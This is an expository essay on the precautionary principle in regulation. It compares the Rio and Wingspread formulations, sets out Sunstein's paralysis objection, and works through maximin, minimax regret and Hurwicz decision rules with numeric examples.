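# The precautionary principle under Knightian uncertainty and incommensurable harms

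## What precautionary principles say, and the kinds of uncertainty they address

A precautionary principle allows or requires people to act against a serious threat before they have full scientific proof of it. Since the 1980s, governments have written such principles into international agreements on chlorofluorocarbons, biodiversity and climate change, and in 1992 the European Union put one into its treaty. Much of the impetus came from past mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the chance that it caused lung disease because nobody had proved the link, and by the time somebody did, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

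There are many precautionary principles, and they differ over how bad a threat must be to justify precautions, how much evidence of the threat is needed, and what people should do in response. Much of the disagreement about precaution is about which principle people have in mind.

### The Rio and Wingspread formulations

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is among the most quoted versions of the precautionary principle. It commits states to a "precautionary approach" to the environment, according to their capabilities. Its central clause prohibits using "lack of full scientific certainty" as "a reason for postponing" cost-effective protective measures where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage".

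Six years later, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists from the United States, Canada and Europe met at the Wingspread conference and drew up their own version. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens to harm human health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The proponent of the activity, rather than the public, bears the burden of proof. The group also wanted the decision process to be open and democratic, involve the people the activity might affect, and consider every alternative, including doing nothing.

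The Rio version is the weaker of the two. A government that leaves a suspect pesticide on the market can comply with Principle 15 as long as it does not use the lack of proof as its justification. It may argue that a ban would cost too much, that the damage would not be serious, or that it lacks the means to act. The Wingspread version rules out most of these arguments. The harm need not be serious, there is no condition about cost, and the manufacturer loses if the evidence stays inconclusive. But the Wingspread version does not specify which measures to take, so it does not require a ban, and a warning label might be enough. Neither version specifies how plausible a threat must be before it counts, and much of the later argument starts from that omission.

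### Three parts and three roles

Versions of the precautionary principle differ in wording but share a structure, which the philosopher of science Daniel Steel calls a "tripod" in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. The harm condition specifies what kind of damage matters, and the knowledge condition specifies how strong the evidence for the threat must be. The remedy is the precaution that the principle recommends once a threat meets both conditions. Steel's two sample versions compare with the official texts as follows.

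| Version | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Short of full scientific certainty | No postponing of cost-effective measures on that ground |
| Wingspread | Harm to health or the environment | Some causal links not fully established | Precautionary measures, of no stated kind |
| Steel's first sample | Irreversible harm | The harm is possible | Ban the activity |
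| Steel's second sample | Irreversible harm | Some scientific evidence of the harm | Substitute an alternative, if feasible |

Steel's two sample versions of the principle share a harm condition and almost nothing else. The first would ban a great deal, because it is hard to show that an activity could not do irreversible harm. The second applies only where somebody has produced evidence and a workable substitute exists. An objection that defeats the first may therefore not apply to the second.

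Some writers, including the philosopher Per Sandin, add a fourth element, the force of the recommendation, meaning whether the precaution is mandatory or merely permissible. Steel prefers to treat this separately, arguing that one must know what a principle recommends before asking whether to obey it. Much of the difference between Rio and Wingspread is in this force, since Rio forbids one excuse for delay while Wingspread calls for action.

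A principle with this structure can still be used in quite different ways, most obviously to choose among options. For example, a regulator who must set the limit for arsenic in drinking water at 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion can use a precautionary principle to select one of the three. The usual candidate is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

The precautionary principle can also constrain how officials decide. Steel's "meta-precautionary principle", for example, requires the regulator to avoid any decision rule that scientific uncertainty would paralyse, such as one under which no arsenic limit may change until the toxicology is complete. It does not determine what the limit should be. On one natural reading, Principle 15 is also a constraint of this type, because it bans one kind of argument. Constraints can be much stricter. The Internet Encyclopedia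 of Philosophy reports one, formulated by the philosopher Martin Peterson, that rules out every option with a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than some fixed threshold. The regulator must choose among any remaining options by other means.

The last use of precautionary principles concerns evidence. A study of a chemical can go wrong by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. Scientists ordinarily guard harder against false alarms, because a false claim will mislead the research that builds on it. A regulator who wrongly declares a substance safe may do far more damage than one who wrongly declares it dangerous, so several philosophers want regulators to accept more false alarms to reduce misses. Critics object that systematically giving extra weight to evidence on one side distorts beliefs. Defenders answer that regulation and research have different aims. One practice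 in toxicology seems to avoid the objection altogether. Toxicologists take a dose that animals tolerated and divide it, usually by 100, to get an acceptable dose for humans. They use this as a cautious assumption until they have something better, without asserting that the substance is a hundred times more poisonous to people.

Burden of proof belongs with these questions of evidence, though the encyclopedia classes it as procedure. The Wingspread clause is more reasonably read as requiring a company to show to some standard that its product is safe, where previously its opponents had to show harm to some standard. Critics sometimes take it to require absolute certainty of safety, which nobody could provide. Shifting the burden affects what people learn about a product's risks, because a firm that must show safety before selling has a reason to run tests, while one that may sell until somebody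 proves harm has a reason not to.

These roles are open to different objections. Failure to select an option is a serious objection to a decision rule but not to a constraint, which is not meant to select one.

### Risk, bounded uncertainty, Knightian uncertainty and ignorance

"Lack of full scientific certainty" covers several different situations, and the standard terms for them come from economics. Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) distinguishes chances that people can measure from chances they cannot, in order to explain why some businesses earn profits that competition does not eliminate.

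In this vocabulary, people face risk when they know the possible outcomes and their probabilities well enough to use them. Knight gives the example of a champagne producer who cannot tell which bottles will burst, but the proportion that burst is practically constant. The loss therefore becomes a fixed cost, like wages or glass. Fire insurance also turns uncertain losses into a fixed cost for householders, by pooling many buildings. Knight wrote that measurable uncertainty of this sort "is not in effect an uncertainty at all".

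Knightian uncertainty is the case in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer cannot calculate the probability that the expansion will be profitable from past frequencies, because there are not enough sufficiently similar expansions, or from symmetry, as one can with a die. The manufacturer will still form an estimate and a view about how far to trust it. Knight's point was that this estimate is expressed as a probability but has neither basis for one.

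John Maynard Keynes independently reached a similar position in the same year, 1921. He argued that many probabilities have no numerical value, and that some cannot even be ranked against each other. Suppose a person setting out for a walk sees a high barometer and black clouds. Keynes thought that there is sometimes no answer to whether rain is more likely than not, and that the walker may as well decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella. In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), he wrote that roulette was not uncertain in the relevant sense and the weather was only moderately so, but that nobody could calculate any probability for the price of copper twenty years ahead.

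A third case lies between these two. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls it bounded uncertainty, in which people know only that a probability falls within a range. A commuter may know, for example, that a train is late somewhere between one day in ten and one day in five, but not where in that range the true figure lies. A range from 1.99% to 2% is practically the same as a risk, while one from 1% to 99% is hardly better than having no probability.

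Ignorance is the worst of the four positions because some of the possible outcomes are unknown. Someone who finds an unlabelled drum of powder in the shed of a new house cannot list everything it might do, let alone say how likely each outcome is.

The borders between these categories are not sharp, and authors draw them in different places. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts partial or imprecise probabilities as uncertainty, so its "uncertainty" covers both the bounded and the Knightian kind. Research can also move a problem from ignorance to uncertainty, or from uncertainty to risk. That is sometimes a reason to wait, but waiting has downsides too, and the same lack of information makes them hard to calculate.

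Some economists doubt that Knightian uncertainty exists, because one can always press a person for betting odds. Sunstein thinks it does exist, and borrows a reply from the social theorist Jon Elster. One could get a political scientist to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but it is hard to imagine anyone acting on that number. The reply seems right, and it shows that a person can have a number without having a reason to rely on it, but it does not show what to rely on instead.

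Knight himself is less help on that point than his place in the debate suggests. He held that whether uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to a person facing one isolated decision, because the person turns an opinion into odds and acts on them like any other odds. Measurability matters when there are many cases to pool. A catastrophe that can happen only once cannot be pooled, so anyone who wants a special rule for choosing under Knightian uncertainty needs an argument beyond the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty.

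### Incommensurable and irreversible harms

Decision-makers may lack a way to compare outcomes, as well as probabilities for them. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis puts lives, landscapes and profits on one scale by asking what people would pay for them, or what they would accept in compensation for losing them. Two outcomes are incommensurable when no common scale measures both or, in a second sense, when neither is better and they are not equally good. The economist Jonathan Aldred appeals to incommensurability to explain how some outcomes could be so bad that no potential gain outweighs them. This is a further claim, because a loss that outweighs every gain ranks at the bottom, whereas two outcomes that are incommensurable in the second sense have no ranking between them. Theories of incommensurability differ over which of these ideas can support precaution.

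A harm is irreversible when nobody can undo it, or when undoing it would be prohibitively expensive. The extinction of a species is a clear example. The Rio Declaration refers to "serious *or* irreversible" damage, which taken literally would include trivial permanent damage. The philosopher David Resnik instead treats reversibility as one factor in how serious a threat is, along with the size of the potential harm. Permanence may also matter because keeping a choice open until more is known has value, which economists call option value.

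### A regulator's choice, as an illustration

In a simple hypothetical case, a regulator must either permit or restrict a new technology that will turn out to be harmless or hazardous. The figures give each outcome's overall value on a single scale. Restricting the technology preserves a little of the benefit if it is harmless and avoids the damage if it is hazardous.

| | Technology is harmless | Technology is hazardous |
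|---|---|---|
| Permit | +100 | −1,000 |
| Restrict | +10 | 0 |

Neither option is better in both columns. Let *p* be the probability that the technology is hazardous. The expected value of an option is the sum of its results, each multiplied by its probability:

Permit: 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 100 − 1,100*p*

Restrict: 10(1 − *p*) + 0*p* = 10 − 10*p*

The two expected values are equal when 90 = 1,090*p*, so the break-even probability is *p* = 90/1,090, or about 8.3%. Restriction has the higher expected value above that probability, and permission has the higher expected value below it. The regulator forgoes 90 by restricting a harmless technology and loses 1,000 by permitting a hazardous one. The worse the hazard, the smaller the probability that justifies restriction. If the payoff from permitting a hazardous technology were −10,000, the break-even probability would fall to about 0.9%,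 and if it were −100, the probability would rise to about 47%.

With a known risk, then, the regulator only has to compare *p* with 8.3%. Bounded uncertainty is often manageable too. If *p* lies somewhere between 10% and 20%, restriction is better throughout the range, so the regulator doesn't need a more precise estimate. But the range might instead be 1% to 10%, which is one of Sunstein's own examples of what analysts might be able to say about a catastrophic harm. At 1%, permission is worth 89 and restriction 9.9, but at 10%, permission is worth −10 and restriction 9. Because the break-even point falls within this range, the regulator can't tell from these calculations which option is better.

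Sunstein describes a related method, break-even analysis, for cases where the amounts at stake are uncertain but fall within known limits. If a technology costs society $500 million and brings between $600 million and $500 billion in benefits, a ban would be a mistake whatever the probabilities, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. He concedes that the method fails when a technology brings $900 million in benefits and nobody can assign probabilities to a wide spectrum of exceptionally serious harms.

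What should the regulator do if no probability can be given, not even a range that falls on one side of 8.3%? And what should the regulator do if the −1,000 cannot be put on the same scale as the +100? The second problem would remain even if the probability were known. The break-even probability is a ratio between a forgone benefit and an avoided loss, so it cannot be computed without a common scale for the two. A regulator who knew that *p* was 3% would then have no break-even probability to compare it with.

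## The objection that precaution forbids everything or adds nothing

The best-known critics of the precautionary principle argue that no version of it can guide a regulator who cannot compute a break-even probability. On their view, any version strong enough to require a restriction also forbids that restriction, and any version weak enough to avoid this contradiction only repeats what nearly everyone already accepts.

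### How a strong principle forbids both options

Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) argues against strong versions of the principle, which he takes to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. To avoid attacking an absurd position, he adds that the risk must be scientifically plausible, but he sets that threshold very low. Any risk that meets it creates a presumption in favour of stringent controls.

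The simplest complaint about such a rule is that it would impoverish any society that followed it. Sunstein partly agrees, but points out that if poverty endangers people, a precautionary principle should also require precautions against poverty. He argues more generally that a strong principle "leads in no direction at all", because it forbids any course of action that plausibly risks serious harm. Leaving a hazard alone plausibly risks serious harm, and so does acting against it. The principle therefore forbids both, along with every compromise between them, since a half-measure carries some of each risk.

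Everything here depends on the claim that precautions are themselves dangerous. Sunstein gives three reasons to believe it. A restriction may stop people from getting something that would have kept them alive, such as a new medicine. It may push them towards a substitute with its own hazards. It also costs money, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Some of his cases are these:

| Precaution | Possible harm without it | Possible harm from it |
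|---|---|---|
| Long testing of new medicines | Injuries from unsafe drugs | Deaths among patients who are still waiting |
| Ban on nuclear power | Reactor accidents | Air pollution and warming from coal |
| Ban on asbestos | Lung disease | Cancers from some of the substitutes |
| Limits on ground-level ozone | Various illnesses and some deaths | More cataracts and skin cancer |
| Ban on genetically modified crops | Ecological damage | Hunger that cheaper food would have relieved |

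When the United States government considered lowering the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion, estimates of the lives this would save ranged from 5 to 112 a year, and the cost was over $200 million a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency said that the expense of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, and that their customers had then dug wells with even worse water.

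The $200 million might also cause deaths directly. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, a shorter statement of the argument, reports estimates that one person dies for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million that regulation costs. At those rates the stricter limit would kill about 29, 13 or 4 people a year. He stresses that researchers dispute the effect itself, and he endorses none of the figures. His argument doesn't depend on them, because a strong principle requires only a plausible suspicion of harm, and reasonable people suspect harm from both limits.

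Cautious assumptions about evidence can create the same problem. Some research suggests that many substances that are toxic at high doses are beneficial at low ones. When nobody knows what a particular poison does at very low doses, a regulator may assume as a precaution that it still does a little damage, and remove the last traces of it. If the substance is beneficial at those doses, removing it makes people sicker.

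Sunstein offers a psychological explanation for why so many governments still believe that the principle guides them. He argues that people mind losses more than missed gains and notice the risks that come easily to mind, so they focus on one hazard and overlook others. European governments have been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, but less cautious about mad cow disease. In his view, a country can be highly cautious about some risks, but it is logically impossible to be highly cautious about all of them.

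### Catastrophes that are merely possible

The philosopher Neil Manson reached a similar conclusion in 2002 without relying on facts about medicines or water. Turner and Hartzell (2004) summarise his argument in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. Manson considers what he calls the catastrophe principle, which requires a remedy whenever an activity might, for all anyone knows, cause a catastrophe. He compares it to Pascal's wager, in which the mere possibility of eternal punishment is enough reason to become a Christian. A standard objection to the wager is that other gods are possible too, including one who punishes people for adopting beliefs to protect themselves.

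Catastrophes raise the same problem. Suppose somebody proposes a ban on gene-editing research because it might release an organism that kills everyone. For all anyone knows, the ban might leave humanity without a defence against a natural plague that would also kill everyone. A defender of the principle could add a clause saying that the remedy must not itself risk catastrophe. But if a bare possibility of catastrophe counts as a risk, no remedy could satisfy the clause, and the principle would never apply.

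Manson's argument is more general than Sunstein's and easier to answer. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, point out that lacking full proof of a hazard differs from having no evidence of it. Swedish fishermen once objected that the principle would end all fishing, but Sandin and colleagues found no authoritative version that demands precautions without any particular evidence of a hazard. They suggest two ways to exclude far-fetched threats.

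One reply to the objection is to state how much evidence triggers precaution. Swedish chemicals law did this in 1985 by requiring a "reasonable scientific foundation". Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, quotes a version that applies only where a "scientifically plausible mechanism" leads from the activity to a catastrophe. If scientists can describe such a mechanism for the research but not for the ban, Manson's symmetry no longer holds.

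The other is a de minimis threshold, a probability below which regulators disregard a threat. Sandin and colleagues imagine a food colouring that gives each person one chance in 10<sup>19</sup> of cancer over a 70-year life. If eight billion people ate it all their lives, the expected number of cancers would be less than a billionth of one, and any sensible threshold would exclude the threat. Applying a threshold requires less knowledge than calculating an expected value, because the regulator only has to know whether the probability is above or below it. Under Knightian uncertainty nobody knows even that, so a threshold of evidence seems the better choice.

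Turner and Hartzell argue that the more evidence a precautionary principle requires, the less often it applies while the science is unsettled, which is when people wanted it to apply. This is a real drawback, but its size depends on how much evidence the principle requires. Sunstein notes that the early evidence against tobacco was suggestive before it was conclusive. A threshold set between the two would have let governments act in the interval.

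However, no threshold of this kind answers Sunstein's objection. He already included one in the principle he attacks, and the harm from coal smoke would exceed a much higher threshold.

### Whether a wider view of the options removes the conflict

Sandin and colleagues reply separately to the objection that precautions can be dangerous, blaming the way people frame the decision. A regulator who considers only what pesticides do to the environment may ban them and cause crop failure and famine. But a regulator who maximised expected utility over the same short list of effects would go wrong too, because no decision rule can account for a consequence left off the list. They advise applying the precautionary principle to the precautions it recommends.

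This is a fair answer to the complaint they were addressing, that precaution increases risk, but it does not help against paralysis. When a regulator adds famine to the list of harms, an expected-utility calculation weighs it against the ecological damage and yields a new verdict. A strong precautionary principle has no weights, so if pesticides and a ban on pesticides both plausibly threaten serious harm, it forbids both. Applying the principle to its own remedies is therefore what produces the paralysis.

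Ahteensuu (2007), in *Defending the precautionary principle against three criticisms*, concedes that the principle gives contradictory guidance when acting and not acting both carry unacceptable risks. He would reword it so that a precaution qualifies only if it does not plausibly impose an unacceptable risk of its own. This helps fairly often, because precautions vary in strength. A pesticide ban may threaten the harvest where a warning label or further testing would not, and Sunstein himself does not object to cheap measures that reduce a possible risk. But if every measure strong enough to matter carries a serious risk, the reworded principle recommends none of them, which removes the contradiction but leaves the regulator no better off.

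Much of the objection depends on whether a forgone benefit counts as a harm. Kramer, Zaaijer and Verweij, in *The Precautionary Principle and the Tolerability of Blood Transfusion Risks* (2017), discuss policies that require expensive blood tests and turn away gay men as donors because tolerance for transfusion risks is so low. They propose that the principle must be applied consistently, so that it never prescribes a precaution it must also forbid because of the harm that precaution might do. They also reject precautions that cause more harm than they prevent, or more harm than an adequate alternative. They count opportunity costs, the good that the same resources could have done elsewhere, as harms.

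A reply, *Constraints on the Precautionary Principle and the Problem of Uncertainty* (2017), accepts these constraints but argues that counting opportunity costs has a potentially devastating result, because on a standard definition of uncertainty one must then give up either the precautionary principle or the demand for consistency. Presumably this is because money spent on blood tests could have gone to something else that might have saved lives, and without probabilities nobody can show that deaths from forgoing the alternative are less likely than the infections the tests are meant to prevent. Every precaution that costs anything then threatens harm, so the principle forbids it. The reply proposes to avoid this result by redefining uncertainty.

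A defender could remove the conflict over medicines by denying that forgone benefits are harms, but this would ignore people who die for lack of a drug. The denial also looks much like the loss aversion that Sunstein thinks explains the principle's popularity. It would not remove the conflict over nuclear power, because coal smoke is a harm by any definition.

All of this concerns contradictory advice about particular cases. In 2006, Peterson, a co-author of *Five charges*, went on to raise the more formal question of whether a precautionary rule is consistent with other principles of rational choice. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* returns to that question.

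### What is left of the weak versions

If strong versions of the principle forbid too much, one could adopt a weak version instead, such as Rio's Principle 15. Sunstein does not object to weak versions but says they "state a truism". People fasten seat belts and buy smoke detectors without proof that they will have an accident, and no sensible government waits for certainty either. Sandin and colleagues, who defend the principle, largely agree. They think Rio's version says little more than that people should not argue from ignorance, and they set it aside as having limited philosophical interest.

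Critics argue that the precautionary principle adds nothing if it means only that action doesn't require proof of harm. If it requires action against every plausible threat, they argue, it forbids its own remedies, because those remedies can also pose plausible threats.

A truism can still be useful when people deny it. Sunstein cites a 1998 survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until it was certain to be a problem. Companies that would gain from delay have a reason to spread that opinion, and a weak principle rules it out. But the regulator in the earlier example already accepts that proof is unnecessary and wants to know whether to permit the technology, which a weak principle doesn't settle.

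Some versions fall in between, such as the European Commission's guidance of 2000, which asks officials to keep precautionary measures in proportion to their chosen level of protection and to examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. Sunstein finds most of this sensible, but he objects that the more the principle is amended in this direction, the more it resembles weighing benefits against costs. It would then avoid paralysis only by becoming the method it was supposed to correct. Steel disagrees, arguing that precautions can be kept in proportion to threats without turning the principle into cost-benefit analysis.

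### What the Wingspread text leaves open

Turner and Hartzell object instead that the principle is too vague to yield any verdicts. They take the Wingspread statement, the closest thing to a canonical text, and try to fill its gaps one at a time.

The statement says that "precautionary measures should be taken" without saying who should take them or who should pay, and even abstaining from an activity costs something. Turner and Hartzell try assigning the duty to whoever carries out the risky activity or contributes to it. That would work for a single factory. With genetically modified food, it is less clear whether the many American shoppers who buy it unlabeled count as contributing.

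It is also unclear what counts as a threat. Spraying pesticide over whole counties plainly harms the environment, but using a little weed killer in a kitchen garden may not. Intuition is a poor guide, since people long believed that forest fires always did damage, and ecologists now say otherwise. The statement also covers both human health and the environment without ranking them, so it doesn't help decide whether to grow a new crop that might relieve hunger but harm an ecosystem.

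The statement also sets no upper limit on precaution. A "precautionary measure" could mean giving up the activity, making harm less likely, limiting the damage, or arranging in advance to repair it. After any of these, somebody can nearly always think of a further step that would make people slightly safer. Turner and Hartzell try requiring the most cost-effective measure, but identifying it requires understanding roughly how the activity causes harm, and the principle is for cases in which nobody understands this.

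Some critics suspect that the principle is plausible only because it is vague. They think it may rally people who care about the environment and future generations, but that this does not make it a rule for decisions.

Vagueness is probably the easiest of the charges to fix. Sandin and colleagues observe that a rule such as "only perform those risk reductions that are scientifically justified" is no more precise than the precautionary principle. They admit that this is a weak defence, because older rules have court cases and official guidance to make up for their wording. Their better answer is that a regulator can specify the principle's harm condition, knowledge condition, remedy and force. Ahteensuu adds that legal principles in general give a reason for deciding one way without settling the case, and that nobody proposes to abandon them all. Turner and Hartzell have shown that several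 revisions of one text have problems, but not that every version must.

Their point about cost-effectiveness is harder to dismiss, because it leads back to Sunstein's argument. Any upper limit on precaution seems to require comparing a measure's costs with the harm it prevents.

### What a reconstruction must supply

To survive these objections, the principle needs a threshold of evidence high enough to exclude merely imagined threats but low enough to allow action before there is proof. The same threshold must apply to the risks of precautions and of the activities they restrict. Otherwise, the regulator avoids paralysis only by ignoring the risks that precautions create.

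The principle also needs a way to compare the risks of a remedy with the risks of going without it, because a principle that forbids every option above some level of danger may forbid them all. In the arsenic case, suppose the worst result of keeping the old limit is 112 deaths a year and the worst result of the stricter limit, leaving private wells aside, is 29. A rule that compares worst outcomes favours the stricter limit, even though people may die under either limit.

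The principle's recommendations must also sometimes differ from those of ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Sunstein cites a finding that people appear willing to spend about $5 million to prevent one expected death. At that price, a limit costing $200 million a year is worthwhile if it saves more than 40 lives a year, but the estimates ranged from 5 to 112. Without probabilities for those estimates, cost-benefit analysis can't determine whether the limit is worthwhile. A precautionary principle would add something if it gave the regulator a reason to adopt the stricter limit anyway, and if that reason did not also require every other precaution against a bad worst case.

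## The case for avoiding the worst outcome when probabilities are unknown

Comparing worst outcomes would let the regulator reach a verdict on arsenic without using probabilities. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner bases a precautionary principle on maximin, the rule of comparing options by their worst outcomes, but applies it only to cases that meet certain conditions. Most of the dispute about his principle is over whether real threats meet those conditions.

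### Gardiner's Rawlsian principle

Gardiner took most of his conditions from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what position they would occupy in it, and argued that people in that situation should follow maximin. He did not recommend it in general. As Sunstein reports, Rawls thought of maximin as a rule of thumb for special circumstances, and he named three features that make it reasonable, above all when they occur together. Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, gives Gardiner's version of them:

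1. The decision-makers lack information about the probabilities of the outcomes, or have reason to discount it sharply.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options they reject have outcomes that they can hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that only realistic threats count, and calls the result the Rawlsian core precautionary principle.

Sunstein illustrates maximin with a choice between two offers. One will either pay $100 or get the chooser shot, and the other will either pay $50 or earn a slap on the wrist. Maximin recommends the $50 offer because its worst outcome, a slap, is better than being shot. Sunstein points out that the $100 offer might be better if the chooser were 99.99999% certain to get the money, so the example depends on the probabilities being unknown. It also depends on the prize being small. If the riskier offer might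 cure a disease that had left the chooser bedridden, many people would at least hesitate before turning it down.

These conditions let Gardiner answer a famous objection to maximin by the economist John Harsanyi, which Clarke recounts. Someone can take a tedious, badly paid job in New York, where they are now, or an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The plane might crash, so maximin recommends the New York job. Rawls and Gardiner agree that this is bad advice, but reply that maximin doesn't apply here, because the chooser cares a good deal about the better job and can look up how often planes crash.

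Clarke also credits Gardiner with avoiding the paralysis that Sunstein finds in strong precautionary principles. Those principles test one action at a time, whereas maximin compares the available options and selects the one whose worst outcome is least bad, even if every option could end in disaster. Maximin requires only that the worst outcomes be comparable.

Climate change is Gardiner's main application. He argues that the size, distribution and timing of the damage are uncertain because the climate system is complex, and that the damage may be catastrophic. He admits that stabilising emissions would be expensive in absolute terms, but thinks the world economy could manage it, and that the cost is modest compared with the damage climate change might do. He believes genetically modified crops also meet his conditions.

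Elster had used maximin to argue against nuclear power in 1983. According to Sunstein, he thought it the right rule when people can identify the worst case and the alternatives have the same best consequences. Elster requires the possible gains to be equal, which is hard to establish for real technologies, whereas Gardiner lets them differ as long as nobody cares much about the difference. Elster dismissed sun, wind and water as "interesting side options", and Sunstein asks what implicit probability judgement lay behind that remark. Sunstein thinks the examples of nuclear power and genetically modified crops have become less convincing over time, though he still respects the reasoning.

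### Three rules for the regulator's choice

Minimax regret, like maximin, is one of several rules that need no probabilities. An option's regret is the gap between its result and the best result the regulator could have had in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the earlier example, the largest regret from restriction is the 90 forgone if the technology is harmless, and the largest regret from permission is the 1,000 lost if it is hazardous.

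The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of each option's worst and best results. The worst result gets a weight α between 0 and 1, and the best result gets the remaining 1 − α. A regulator who sets α at 1 is following maximin. One who sets it at 0 is following maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome. For the regulator's two options, the averages are:

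Permit: 100(1 − α) − 1,000α = 100 − 1,100α

Restrict: 10(1 − α) + 0α = 10 − 10α

| Rule | Permit | Restrict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst result) | −1,000 | 0 | Restrict |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 1,000 | 90 | Restrict |
| Hurwicz (weighted average) | 100 − 1,100α | 10 − 10α | Permit only if α is below about 8.3% |

The critical value of α, 8.3%, equals the break-even probability because both options do worst if the technology is hazardous and best if it is harmless, so α multiplies the same numbers that the probability did. But α measures how pessimistic the regulator chooses to be, not how likely the hazard is. With more than two possible states, the two figures could differ, because the Hurwicz rule uses only each option's best and worst results, while an expected value uses all of them.

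The rules give different results when the possible loss is small. Suppose permitting a hazardous technology caused a loss of 1 instead of 1,000. Restriction would still be the maximin choice, because −1 is worse than 0. But the largest regret from permission would be 1, against 90 from restriction, so permission would be the minimax regret choice. It would also be the Hurwicz choice unless α exceeded about 99%. Hardly any regulator would give up a benefit of 90 to avoid a loss of 1.

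Gardiner's conditions exclude cases like that one. In a table of this kind, the Hurwicz rule's recommendation changes when α equals the forgone gain divided by the sum of the forgone gain and the avoided loss, here 90/(90 + 1,000). If the gain matters little and the loss is unacceptable, this fraction is close to zero. Minimax regret then recommends the same option as maximin, and so does the Hurwicz rule for almost any α. Under Elster's condition, where the best outcomes are equal, the Hurwicz rule recommends the option with the better worst outcome at every α above zero. Someone can therefore accept maximin's recommendation in Gardiner's cases while giving the worst outcome much less weight than maximin does.

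### Farber's weighted version

In *Uncertainty* (2012), the legal scholar Daniel Farber instead proposes an α-precautionary principle based on the Hurwicz rule. Officials applying it must decide three things: the best outcome plausible enough to consider, the worst outcome worth considering, and how much weight to put on each. He thinks politicians and the public can understand these questions, and that this approach leaves the value judgements to officials instead of hiding them in technical analysis.

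Farber also explains why probabilities may be unknown for extreme outcomes, where they matter most. Extreme events are rare, so the data seldom include any, and analysts can't tell how quickly the probabilities fall as the outcomes get worse. Feedback makes such errors dangerous because a small increase can have a much larger effect than a small decrease. If a microphone is already picking up some sound from its own loudspeaker, turning the amplifier down slightly helps a little, but turning it up slightly can produce a shriek. Gardiner's condition about probabilities may therefore hold for an activity's catastrophic outcomes even when scientists know a good deal about the moderate ones.

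Farber estimates the cost of doing nothing about climate change as α times the worst-case harm plus (1 − α) times the best-case harm. If the worst case is a loss of $1 trillion, the best case is no loss, and the two get equal weight, avoiding the risk is worth up to $500 billion. He then considers a very optimistic official, who gives the worst case a weight of only 1% and believes warming would bring a $1 trillion benefit in the best case. If the worst case is the collapse of the world economy, at a cost of $1,000 trillion, the cost of doing nothing is 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1, or about $9 trillion.

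This calculation uses a figure for world consumption that is a tenth of the estimate Farber cites, $10,000 trillion. Using his cited estimate would raise the answer to about $99 trillion. The correction strengthens his case for spending on climate policy, but it also shows how much depends on the worst case that officials select. Deciding which catastrophes are plausible enough to include is itself a rough judgement of probability.

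Farber's principle supports a different policy for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. Some nanomaterials have damaged the lungs of mice and the brains of fish, but the technology might provide cancer treatments and clean water. Farber would not stop research, because that would rule out the best case. He recommends studying the safety of current uses and restricting those that may expose the public until more is known. Maximin could not justify this difference in treatment, because it does not count the technology's possible benefits.

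The drawback of this flexibility is that somebody must choose α. In the regulator's example, an official who sets α at 5% will permit the technology and one who sets it at 10% will restrict it, and no evidence about the technology could show which official is right. Farber suggests that an oversight agency could publish benchmark values, and that officials might settle on norms with experience. This would make decisions consistent, but it would not show that the agreed value is correct.

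### Whether the gains can be set aside

Sunstein first objects that Gardiner's principle risks being trivial. If people could remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for $1, they should obviously pay. But the precautions that governments argue about usually cost much more. Sunstein expects that applying maximin to climate change would raise energy prices and probably increase unemployment and poverty. It might keep people at home indefinitely if applied to pandemics, and it would eliminate large benefits along with the dangers if applied to modified crops or artificial intelligence. He argues that Gardiner would have to drop the condition about gains to use the rule in such cases, and it is far from obvious that people should follow maximin without that condition.

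Gardiner's condition is that people care *relatively* little about what they give up. A sacrifice can be large and still meet this condition if it is small compared with the threatened loss. Without probabilities, cost-benefit analysis often can't determine whether to make such a sacrifice. A principle that recommends making it is therefore not trivial, though it does require some way to compare the sacrifice with the threat.

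Sunstein uses a choice between two options to show that whether maximin is sensible depends on what the numbers stand for. The first option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst outcome of −5, while the second has a best outcome of 15 and a worst outcome of −6. Maximin selects the first to avoid the −6. The second looks better if the difference between −5 and −6 is a slight inconvenience and the extra 5 would transform someone's life, but maximin becomes much more attractive if that difference is a matter of life and death. If the numbers are all on one scale, the Hurwicz rule selects the second option unless α, the weight on the worst outcome, is above five-sixths. Minimax regret also selects the second if both options would turn out well or badly in the same circumstances, because the largest regret is then 5 for the first option and 1 for the second.

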